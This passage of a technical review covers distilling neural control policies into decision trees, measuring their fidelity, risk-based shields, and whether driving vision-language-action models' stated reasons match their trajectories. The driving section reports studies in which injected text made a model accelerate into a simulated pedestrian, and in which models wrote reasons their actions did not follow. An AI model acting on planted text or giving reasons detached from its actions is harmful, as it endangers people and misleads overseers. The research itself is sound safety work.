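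- **Resistance to small input changes in the full game of Pong.** For five situations, they computed how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. This took under three seconds each. The same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the situations, and didn't finish within an hour for the fifth.

All these results are about the trees. That is fine if the tree replaces the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended, but a proof about the tree does not carry over to a network that is still used to make decisions. For example, the original network did not have the fault behind the losing case in simplified Pong, and Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it had others.

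### Features that mean something

An ordinary decision tree compares one quantity at a time with a threshold. If the right action depends on a combination, such as how far a pole leans plus how fast it is falling, the tree must approximate a sloping boundary with a staircase of tests. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids this by adding a feature modelled on a classical controller that responds both to an error and to how fast it is changing. One test on this feature can replace many others, and the tree needed at most seven layers. The researchers also collected extra examples from the first moments of each run, because the copy had to handle instability at that stage.

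Poor features can make even a tiny tree useless as an explanation. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) copies policies for the video game Ms. Pac-Man into trees, after a neural network has reduced the screen to 16 numbers with no known meaning. In one path, the tree chooses action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. When a language model was used to put this path into plain English, it restated that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs.

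They also copied policies for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where the features are physical quantities. One path leads to firing the main engine if the craft is descending and its rotation rate is below a threshold. An engineer can judge whether this rule makes sense.

### Learning from 36 situations or from all of them

ReShap developed from an earlier method, SILVER, which selects a few situations near the boundaries between actions. It relies on Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input becomes known, across all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

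*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER to games with many actions. Its method computes the Shapley values for each recorded situation and sorts the situations into as many clusters as there are actions. For every pair of clusters, it then finds a situation about equally far from both centres and labels it with the action that the neural policy outputs. The original SILVER inferred this action from the clusters, which becomes ambiguous when there are more than two clusters.

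The researchers tested this method on two video games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, with policies from three standard learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN). Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the copy learns from only 36 situations, although the researchers had recorded 1,000 games. Road Runner has 18 actions and 153 pairs.

The copies were decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Trees generally scored best, and some scored slightly higher than the policy they copied. But action agreement, the share of situations where the copy and the original choose the same action, predicted the score poorly. One logistic regression played badly despite matching the Ms. Pac-Man policy 82.9% of the time, while a tree for Road Runner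 played better than the policy it copied despite matching it only 54.7% of the time.

ReShap drops the selection and fits the copy to every recorded situation. It still computes Shapley values, but only to show which features matter. All the recordings come from the neural policy's runs, so ReShap, unlike VIPER, doesn't train the copy on situations that only the copy gets into.

In both video games, the trees scored about as well as the PPO and DQN policies. The A2C policies always took the same action, so copying them was trivial. The LunarLander results varied much more. The table shows each copy's score as a percentage of the original policy's.

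| Original policy | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the trained policy fires the left engine in some states and the right engine in similar ones, a linear copy can average 1 and 3 and fire the main engine.

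Both teams also tested a Ms. Pac-Man tree on people, 30 in the SILVER study and 50 in the ReShap study. Participants worked out which action the tree would choose in four situations, then rated how much they trusted it on a five-point scale. The papers present the results only as charts. The task measures whether people can follow a tree, which mostly takes comparing numbers with thresholds, and not whether they understand the neural policy.

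The ReShap study is also weak evidence about ReShap's own trees. Its questions use values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published path through the ReShap tree has thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08. The values fit the earlier SILVER paper's tree, which tests those features against thresholds in the thousands.

### Making the tree small enough to read

A tree fitted to many examples can easily become too large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees for a team of cooperating agents, with each tree fitted to 100,000 examples of 50 features each. A tree with 15 layers had about 1,800 tests, and one with 20 layers had about 4,200. In the smaller tree, a person could still trace a single decision through 15 tests, but could not get an overview of the policy.

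Qian and colleagues print only the first three layers of their trees for legibility, but the scores and agreement they report are for the full trees. A reader who follows the printed version may arrive at a different action from the one the full tree gives.

Pruning removes branches from the tree itself. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied neural policies for ten simulated control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 end points. They then compared three ways of pruning them: limiting the depth, cutting branches where nearly all the examples have the same action, and cutting the branches that the tree uses least. The last method did best on most tasks. It works as follows:

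1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its average reward.
4. If the reward is high enough, keep the change. If not, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Repeat until no node can go without the reward falling too far.

Ringer and Tokic record every accepted simplification and its effect on the reward for reviewers to examine. They call the check in step 4 a non-inferiority test. In medicine, such a test allows for chance variation, but here it only compares an average with a threshold. Suppose the original tree scores 200, and the user allows a loss of 5% per step and 20% in total. The first smaller tree must score at least 190. Each later tree may score up to 10 less than the one before it, but never less than 160.

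Average scores in these tasks can be noisy. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the tree with 1,024 end points scored 236.5, one with 121 scored 136.8, and one with 32 scored 206.4. The scores of individual runs typically varied by about 90 to 160 points, so some changes may pass or fail by luck unless each average covers many runs.

The method can also remove branches that handle emergencies, since these may be the ones the tree uses least. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the reward. But if an emergency never comes up in the test runs, removing the branch that handles it does not lower the reward. For a collision avoidance system, the test runs would have to include many near-collisions.

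Ringer and Tokic did not report action agreement or test the trees with people. They used the number of end points as a stand-in for readability and say user studies are still needed.

### Copies that outperform the original

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that a tree that approximates the original policy poorly also performs poorly. This often holds. On a task where a simulated two-legged figure has to run, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 5,023, while the original policy scored 8,898. VIPER's tree for the same kind of figure scored 4,014, close to its original's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, nearly five times as many as Ringer and Tokic allowed. The original policies were different networks, so tree size may not be the only reason VIPER's tree came closer to its original.

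Some copies, however, score higher than the original policy. In Ringer and Tokic's standard version of LunarLander, the tree scored 233 and the neural policy 149. They suggest that the neural policy was overfitted (too closely tuned to its training) and that the simpler tree generalised better. In ReShap's results for the DQN policy, the logistic regression scored almost twice as much as the original, though it chose the same action in only 73.0% of situations. The decision tree agreed with the original more often, in 78.0% of situations, but scored less than half as much. Relative scores like these can exaggerate differences when the original's score is low, and Qian and colleagues describe this policy as one of their weaker ones.

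Qian and colleagues conclude that the score should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. This is reasonable for choosing a replacement, but a surrogate has to describe a controller that is still in use, including its mistakes. A copy that would have landed safely cannot explain why the original policy crashed.

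## Measuring whether a readable copy is faithful

The usual measure of fidelity is action agreement. For *n* test situations, it is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{copy}(s_i) = \text{controller}(s_i)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. The result depends heavily on which situations the test includes.

Suppose a log of a drone's flights contains 1,000,000 states, and 1,000 of them are emergencies with an obstacle close ahead. Copy A is wrong in 500 of the emergencies and right everywhere else. Copy B is right in every emergency but wrong in 5,000 ordinary states. Suppose also that a wrong action loses 100 points in an emergency and 1 point otherwise.

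| Measure | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in all states | 99.95% | 99.5% |
| Agreement in emergencies | 50% | 100% |
| Total cost of disagreements | 50,000 | 5,000 |

Copy A has the better overall figure, but its predictions of how the drone responds to a close obstacle are wrong half the time.

### What each measure misses

If the copy is meant to explain the controller's decisions, the test should start with states that the controller visits, because people will ask about those. However, a log of normal operation contains little evidence about situations the controller rarely meets. If the copy will replace the controller, the test also needs states from the copy's own runs.

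Engineers should define emergencies before the test, based on the situation rather than the controller's response. For example, they could define an emergency as any state with an obstacle less than two seconds away. Defining it as a state where the controller brakes hard would leave out every emergency in which the controller failed to brake.

Action agreement requires a fixed list of actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* uses a tree to copy a network that outputs a continuous torque, so it reports the mean squared error and the correlation between the network's commands and the tree's. Some error is unavoidable because the tree can output only certain torque values. The correlation can be high even when a few errors are large.

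Loss of return is the controller's average total reward minus the copy's. It can be zero or negative even when the copy behaves quite differently from the controller, as with the LunarLander copy that scored almost twice as much as its original.

A measure weighted by consequences counts each disagreement by how much it changes the expected reward:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,Q(s_i, \text{controller}(s_i)) - Q(s_i, \text{copy}(s_i))\,\right|$$

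*Q* has the same meaning as in VIPER, but VIPER's weights are based on the worst possible action, whereas this formula uses the action the copy chose. The formula ignores disagreements that don't reduce the reward, but these can still matter in an explanation. If the drone can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, a copy that predicts a left turn when the drone turns right loses no reward but misinforms the operator. The values of *Q* can also be wrong. If they come from the trained network, a situation the network wrongly rates as safe gets too little weight.

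Breaking down the overall agreement rate by situation helps, but the error rate in each situation also depends on how often that situation occurs. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trees matched the networks of a simulated five-drone team in 97.9% of held-out states. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred in crowded areas and only 7% within two grid squares of another drone. Because the 7% is a share of the disagreements, about 0.15% of all states were both close to another drone and a disagreement. The trees' error rate in close states would therefore be about 1.5% if drones were that close in 10% of all states, but about 15% if they were that close in only 1%.

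Some explanations, such as ReShap's Shapley values, identify important inputs rather than predict an action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test in which researchers remove the inputs or states that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the controller's performance drops. Removing the others should make little difference. A drop is ambiguous, though, because the controller may perform poorly on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

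### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose a copy agrees with the controller in all *n* emergencies of a test. If its true disagreement rate in emergencies is *p*, and the emergencies are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

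So 300 emergencies without a disagreement give a bound of only 1%. A bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 emergencies. If one state in 1,000 is an emergency, as in the drone's log, that takes about 3 million states of ordinary operation. A single disagreement among the 3,000 emergencies raises the bound to about 0.16%. (The standard method for any number of disagreements is the Clopper-Pearson interval.)

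The emergencies have to be independent, but states a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If each emergency lasts 20 steps, 3,000 emergency states come from only 150 encounters. The cautious calculation uses 150, which gives a bound of 2%. Engineers can produce emergencies deliberately in a simulator, but the bound then applies only to the kinds of emergencies the simulator produces.

Allowing for sampling error can noticeably change a safety estimate. The drone study estimated how neighbouring drones behave from a limited number of runs, with a median of 87 samples for each type of situation. It then put the probability of a collision at 0.3% per run, below the limit of 1%. The study estimates that using 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals instead of single estimates would raise this probability to about 0.8%.

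### How small errors build up over a run

If a readable copy agrees with the original system on 99% of steps and disagreements are independent, the probability that it agrees on all 100 steps of a flight is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The other 63% of flights contain at least one disagreement. An investigator who used the copy to explain every decision in a 100-step flight would therefore probably get at least one wrong.

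If the controller still chooses the actions, an error in explaining one step does not affect the next, because the copy always starts from the state the controller actually reached. Errors can compound when engineers run the copy on its own, for instance to predict a whole flight or to prove something about it. One wrong action can then lead to unfamiliar states, where the copy makes more errors.

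Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAGGER, give two bounds on the damage. Suppose a run has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost. If the copy disagrees with the original in a share *ε* of the states that the original visits, then

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{original}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

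Ross and Bagnell had proved this bound earlier. Roughly, the copy errs at some point in the run with probability up to *Tε*, and after that it may lose up to 1 at each of up to *T* steps.

The second bound applies when *ε* is the disagreement rate in states that the copy itself visits:

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{original}) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps and 1% disagreement, the first bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is uninformative because no run can cost more than that. If the original policy can always recover from a wrong action at a cost of 2, the second bound allows an extra cost of only 2. But close to an obstacle, one wrong action may make a collision unavoidable. Then *u* can be almost as large as *T*, and the second bound is hardly tighter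 than the first.

Later work showed that growth with *T*² can be avoided. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed a training method that penalises a copy for giving the original's action a low probability. They proved that if the original follows one fixed rule throughout the run, the performance gap between it and the copy grows only in proportion to *T*, even without data from the copy's own runs. But the proof assumes that some copy of the chosen form can reproduce the original exactly, which a small decision tree usually cannot do for a neural policy.

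In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the case where no copy of the chosen form is exact. They proved that any training method that adds up errors step by step can produce a copy much worse than the best one available, by a factor that grows with the length of the run. Good agreement at each step therefore does not replace testing small trees on whole runs.

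Bounds of this kind are often too loose to be useful. For the drone trees, the upper bound on the original networks' collision probability is the trees' collision probability plus 4.2 (200 steps × 0.021), which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The researchers therefore ran the original networks 10,000 times. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of runs, compared with 0.3% in the model built from the trees. The gap was wider for capturing all the targets, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the model.

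This is good evidence that the trees give roughly the right collision rate, at least for the random starting positions in the test. But similar rates don't show that the trees and the networks collide in the same runs, so the trees could still explain any particular collision poorly.

### Proving agreement over a whole region

A proof can cover every state in a region, including those that no test has sampled. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of equivalence between neural networks. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in it. They are Top-1 equivalent if, for every input in the region, the same output is highest in both networks, so two controllers would always choose the same action. Checking either property is coNP-complete for networks of a common type, so no known method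 is fast in every case.

A decision tree can be checked one branch at a time, by asking whether the network chooses that branch's action for every input that reaches it. Some branches will usually fail, because the network's boundaries between actions are rarely as straight as the tree's. Teuber and colleagues propose a weaker property for pairs of networks, which requires agreement only where the network is confident. This is easier to prove over large regions, but it leaves out inputs where the network is unsure, and some of those may be emergencies.

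Researchers can also calculate how likely a disagreement is. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) does this for a neural network and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), in a small region around each of 100 test cases. The calculation was demanding even after the researchers cut the forest to eight trees.

Sometimes it is enough to prove that the controller stays within the limits set by a readable model. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) studies a network that chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating, followed by safety checks. It proves that the combined system only does what a simpler, readable controller would also permit, so any guarantee that the car never does something under the simpler controller also holds under the combined system. But a rule that permits both braking and coasting doesn't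 explain why a car always brakes, even though the car complies with it.

A proof about a copy may also not apply to the original system. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves that controllers extracted from trained networks are exactly equivalent to their targets for inputs of any length. It treats whether the networks themselves are equivalent to those targets as a separate question, and a claim that they are requires assumptions that a finite set of experiments cannot establish.

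### Whether a driving model's written reasons match its actions

Some driving systems produce their own explanations. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a reason such as "slow down for the red light", and outputs a trajectory, the path it plans for the next few seconds. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that in some designs the text and the trajectory come from the same visual features, and the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text. Researchers therefore test whether the reason accurately describes the scene, whether it matches the trajectory, and whether changing it changes the trajectory.

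In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) labelled 150 reason-trajectory pairs from Alpamayo 1.5, an open Nvidia model. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the images did not support them. One described a car in the next lane as directly ahead. Reasons for changing lanes were reliable in 16 of 42 cases, compared with 61 of 75 for staying in lane.

Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match their trajectories. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, but a trajectory that matches its reason can still be unsafe.

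Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a much worse match between the same model's text and its trajectories. When Alpamayo 1.5 generated text saying it would move left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. Another model, AutoVLA, ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes.

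The test may overcount Alpamayo's contradictions, since it uses only whether the trajectory ends to the left or right of where the car started. A slight move to the left within a lane that bends right would count as a contradiction. Yu and colleagues accounted for the shape of the road, and their automatic checkers were more accurate when given the car's position relative to its lane.

Even a good match does not show that the reason influenced the action. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the models' stated reasons in the middle of a simulated drive. Of the three models, ORION's reasons best matched its changes in speed. Inserting a reason that ORION had once written before braking shortened its planned path by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words of that reason shortened the path by almost as much (0.43 metres), and repeating the single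 word "depicts" shortened it by about twice as much, so the meaning of the text evidently had little influence.

Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its reasons less often, but it slowed down when the researchers inserted a reason to brake and sped up when they inserted a reason to accelerate. Manalu and colleagues also found that changing the meaning of its text moved its trajectory 14 to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA was consistent about left and right, but removing its text affected it more than most changes to the text's meaning did.

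Models differ in how closely their decisions follow their written reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced a model's written reasoning, and the model's navigation score fell from 72% to 12%, so the text drove its decisions. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) added a small sideways offset to the text data in a model's input, and the model planned an unsafe path while still writing a correct reason.

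A model that acts on its reasons can also act on false ones. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials with the inserted text and always stopped without it. The text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Alpamayo probably relied more on text than it would on a real road because it had not been trained on this simulator's images.

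Training can make a model's stated reasons more consistent. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, check five links between the scene, the steps of the reasoning and the trajectory. After training that rewarded consistency, all five held in 61% of German driving scenes, up from 28%. They warn that a model can pass all five checks and still compute its action without using the text.

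They also used an AI image editor to add hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Their model gave an appropriate reason and a matching response in 7.6% of cases, and the others did so in about 4.5%. This is about five scenes versus three, too small a difference to show that the training helped with rare hazards. All the models did badly, though none had trained on AI-generated images.

### What to report

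A fidelity report should cover at least the four items below. The last column gives them for copy A, assuming its 1,000 emergencies are independent.

| Item | What to state | Copy A |
|---|---|---|
| State distribution | Whether the states come from the controller's runs, the copy's runs or a grid, and whether the copy was fitted to any of them | 1,000,000 states from the controller's own flights, none used for fitting |
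| Emergency subset | How the engineers defined an emergency before the test, how many independent ones it included, and the agreement in them | Obstacle close ahead; 1,000 emergencies; 50% agreement |
| Error bound | The 95% upper bound on disagreement in emergencies and over whole runs, or the region that a proof covers | Up to 53% disagreement in emergencies; whole runs not tested |
| Consequence of disagreement | What the copy and the controller each did in the worst cases, and how much the difference cost | The copy flew straight on where the controller turned; 100 points each time |

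## Explaining a decision by the risk of each action

Engineers can justify an autonomous system's choice by its risk, meaning the probability of breaking a stated safety condition within a stated time. For example, they might explain that a drone turned left because going straight had a 4.9% risk of collision and the limit was 3%. Comparing the risks of different actions requires a model of the environment, such as an MDP. A faithful copy of the drone's policy is not enough, because it only predicts which action the drone will take.

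### How to calculate a risk

An action is as risky as the states it leads to, weighted by how likely each of them is. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action *a* in state *s* over the next *h* steps as

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

The risk of a state is the risk of the safest action available there:

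$$\text{risk}(s,h) = \min_a \text{risk}(s,a,h)$$

A state that breaks the safety condition has a risk of 1. Any other state has a risk of 0 when no steps remain.

Suppose a drone may take an action only if its risk is at most 0.03. If the drone continues on its route, it stays in normal flight with probability 0.9, and that state has a risk of 0.01. With probability 0.1 it develops a fault and enters a state with a risk of 0.4. The risk of continuing is

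$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.049$$

so the drone may not continue. If the probability of a fault were 0.05, the risk would be 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0295, and the drone could go on. The verdict changes at a fault probability of about 0.051. "Continuing was too risky" is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of how often faults occur.

The values 0.01 and 0.4 come from applying the same formulas to later states. Probabilistic model checking applies them to the whole model. As *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* describes, the software first expands a compact description of the model into a full list of states and transitions. The user writes a condition, such as "eventually, a collision occurs", in temporal logic, and the software solves the resulting equations to a chosen precision.

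One common method is to calculate the risk over one step, then over longer and longer horizons. Suppose that each second after a fault, the best action has a 0.3 probability of restoring the drone for good, a 0.2 probability of ending in a collision, and a 0.5 probability of changing nothing. The risk of collision is 0.2 over one second, 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 over two seconds, and 0.35 over three, and it approaches 0.4 over longer periods.

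An explanation therefore has to state the time horizon as well. If the engineers had counted only the first second after a fault, they would have used 0.2 instead of 0.4. Even with a fault probability of 0.1, the risk of continuing would have been 0.029, just under the limit.

### Shields, horizons and missing data

A shield enforces such a limit by blocking actions whose risk is too high. The policy chooses among the remaining actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used probabilistic model checking to compute shields for use during reinforcement learning.

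*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested shields with horizons from 6 to 200 steps. In one task, designed to illustrate deferred risk, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then follows it for 100 steps. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the riskier road, and 40.1% of runs ended in a violation, compared with none at horizons of 100 steps or more. In another task, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5% but also cut the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

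The probabilities in the model are often estimates. If 10 faults occurred in 200 test flights, the estimated fault probability is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4% to 9%. In the drone example, this puts the risk of continuing between about 1.9% and 4.5%, so we cannot tell from these data whether it is below 3%.

An interval MDP stores a lower and an upper bound for each probability instead of a single number. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower bound and allows it.

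A cautious shield treats an action known to be dangerous the same as one that has not been tried often enough. In a simulated task where one aircraft has to avoid another, Brorholt and colleagues found that cautious shields did not always produce safer policies. The agent found a mediocre route early on, and repeated visits made that route look safer than the less explored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. An explanation should therefore give both the lower and upper bounds on an action's risk, because "between 25% and 30%" is a reason to avoid the action, while "between 1% and 30%" is mainly a reason to collect more data.

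### Three levels of explanation

To its user, a shield is itself "a sort of black box", as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) puts it. It is usually a large table that lists the allowed actions for every state and gives no reasons. Rieder and colleagues make it readable by first sorting the states into four categories:

| Category | Risk of the available actions | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
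| Safe | All within the limit | Every action |
| Critical | Some within the limit, some above it | The actions within the limit |
| Dangerous | All above the limit, but no violation yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | The violation has already happened | Nothing |

They then build three levels of tree. In their example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed.

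1. The first tree sorts states into the four categories. The car's state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. Each critical or dangerous branch of that tree has a tree of its own, which gives the allowed actions. In this branch, the car may only brake if the obstacle is less than 5 metres away. If it is farther away, the car may also keep its speed.
3. For a blocked action, an execution tree shows how it could lead to a violation. If the car keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, and from there it hits the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes.

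The software fits the decision trees with dtControl. It computes the first tree in advance and the other two on request. The trees match the shield in every state of the model.

The execution tree is evidence that the risk of the blocked action exceeds the limit. The software builds the tree for the case where the system takes the blocked action and then always chooses the safest action available. It lists the sequences of states that end in a violation, starting with the most likely, and stops once their total probability exceeds the limit.

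In the drone example with a fault probability of 0.1, the probability of a fault followed by a collision one second later is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The probability of a fault followed by a collision after two seconds is 0.01, and after three seconds it is 0.005. These three probabilities add up to 0.035, which is enough to show that continuing exceeds the limit of 0.03. The total risk is 0.049, so the three sequences leave out 0.014.

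Rieder and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a simulated grid with holes in the ice, where each move has a 5% chance of sending the agent in the wrong direction. They set the risk limit at 7.5%. In one square, the shield blocked a move to the north. The execution tree showed sequences ending in a hole with a total probability of 8%, so the risk of that move was at least that high. Because an execution tree contains only failures, an operator could easily mistake a fall for the likely outcome unless the total risk appears next to the tree.

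### How small the trees are

Rieder and colleagues also built shields for a simulated highway and for an aircraft that must stay near the centreline while taxiing. The table compares each shield with a single decision tree for the whole shield and with the first two levels of their method. Tree sizes are in nodes, and the last column is an average.

| Task | Entries in the shield | Single tree | Level 1 | Level 2 |
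|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

For the largest shield, with 232,216 entries, an operator would read a tree of 57 nodes and then one of about 45. The appendix instead gives sizes of just under 70 and 36. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the method does not help, because the single tree has only seven nodes and the first level is just as large.

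The method shortens the explanation of one decision, but may not shorten the description of the whole shield. A binary tree with 57 nodes has 29 end points. If 12 of them were critical and each led to a tree of 45 nodes, the hierarchy would have about 600 nodes, more than the single tree. Individual trees can also be larger than the average. In the two-lane task with variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes.

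As in the fruit-picking task, the trees are small partly because people supplied good conditions to test, such as the distance to the nearest hole or whether the car still has room to brake. For the largest highway task, Rieder and colleagues say that adding one condition for certain special cases would drastically shrink the first tree. The Frozen Lake trees grew when holes covered 20% of the grid, because neighbouring holes made critical states harder to separate from dangerous ones.

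Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and left a user study for future work. As a result, nobody has shown that these trees help operators understand a shield better, or how quickly operators could use them.

Trees that match the shield perfectly also reproduce its mistakes. On the three-lane highway with variable speed, the risk limit was zero, but a few crashes happened during shielded training because the environment model was slightly inaccurate.

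Rieder and colleagues suggest that generative AI could make the explanations understandable to non-specialists. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested whether language models get the underlying facts right. They described seven MDPs to the models in words and asked them questions such as which action was best or which of two states was safer. A probabilistic model checker supplied the correct answers. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-size model passed 70%, and a small model with a billion parameters did worse than random guessing.

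Gross and Spieker deliberately chose difficult cases, so the language models might do better on ordinary ones. Even so, it seems safer to have a model checker calculate the risks and use a language model only to put them into words. Their experiment did not test this, and someone would still need to check the wording against the calculated risks.

### What the shield's trees leave unexplained

The trees explain why the shield allows or blocks each action, but not why the policy picks one of the allowed actions. In a safe state the shield allows every action, so the trees contain no information about the policy's choice.

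When the shield allows only one action, it determines what the system does, but the policy might have chosen that action anyway. To tell whether the shield changed the decision, an investigator needs a log of both the action the policy proposed and the action the system took.

The risk calculation also assumes that the system will take the safest action at every later step, which the policy may not do. *COOL-MC* (2026), which checks learned policies for maintaining a network of bridges, instead builds the policy into the model. Each state then has only one possible action, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no choices. A model checker can compute the policy's risk from this chain.

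The two risks can differ a lot. Suppose the drone's fault probability is 0.05, but its policy handles faults badly, so the risk after a fault is 0.7 instead of 0.4. The risk of continuing is then 0.0445, whereas the calculation based on the safest actions gave 0.0295, which was low enough to allow continuing. A shield may block some of the policy's bad actions after the fault, so engineers should calculate the risk for the policy and shield together.

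Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent chooses between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of failure. The last step always has a 10% chance of failure. Suppose the limit is 0.2. A risky action at the first step, followed by a safe one, has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a shield like that of Rieder and colleagues would allow it. The shield would also allow the risky action at the second step, where the risk is again 0.19. An agent that takes both risky actions fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above the limit.

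To keep the total below 0.2, a shield would have to block the risky action at the second step if the agent had already taken the risky action at the first. A tree that tests only the current situation could not express the reason for the block, which is the agent's earlier action.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk and still allow every safe policy. In their example, the agent is equally likely to reach either of two places, each of which offers a harmless action and a fatal one. If the limit is 0.5, a policy may choose the fatal action in one place but not in both. The shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in the place the agent did not reach, so it must either block some policies that are within the limit or allow some that exceed it. A blocked action therefore does not prove that the policy as a whole was unsafe.

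### Explaining trade-offs

A controller usually has to weigh risk against other goals, because one that only minimised risk might keep the aircraft on the ground. When engineers compute a policy from an MDP with several goals, they can explain an action by what it gains and what it gives up. Explaining every action would take too long, so *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) selects the states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the result.

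Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, look for the shortest list of reasons that proves an action is the best one. They write the expected total reward as

$$V = \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for an outcome and *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the expected number of times it will occur. (If the MDP discounts future rewards, later occurrences count for less.) The method adds the most important terms one at a time and assumes the lowest possible reward for everything it leaves out. It stops when the total is higher than the value of every other action.

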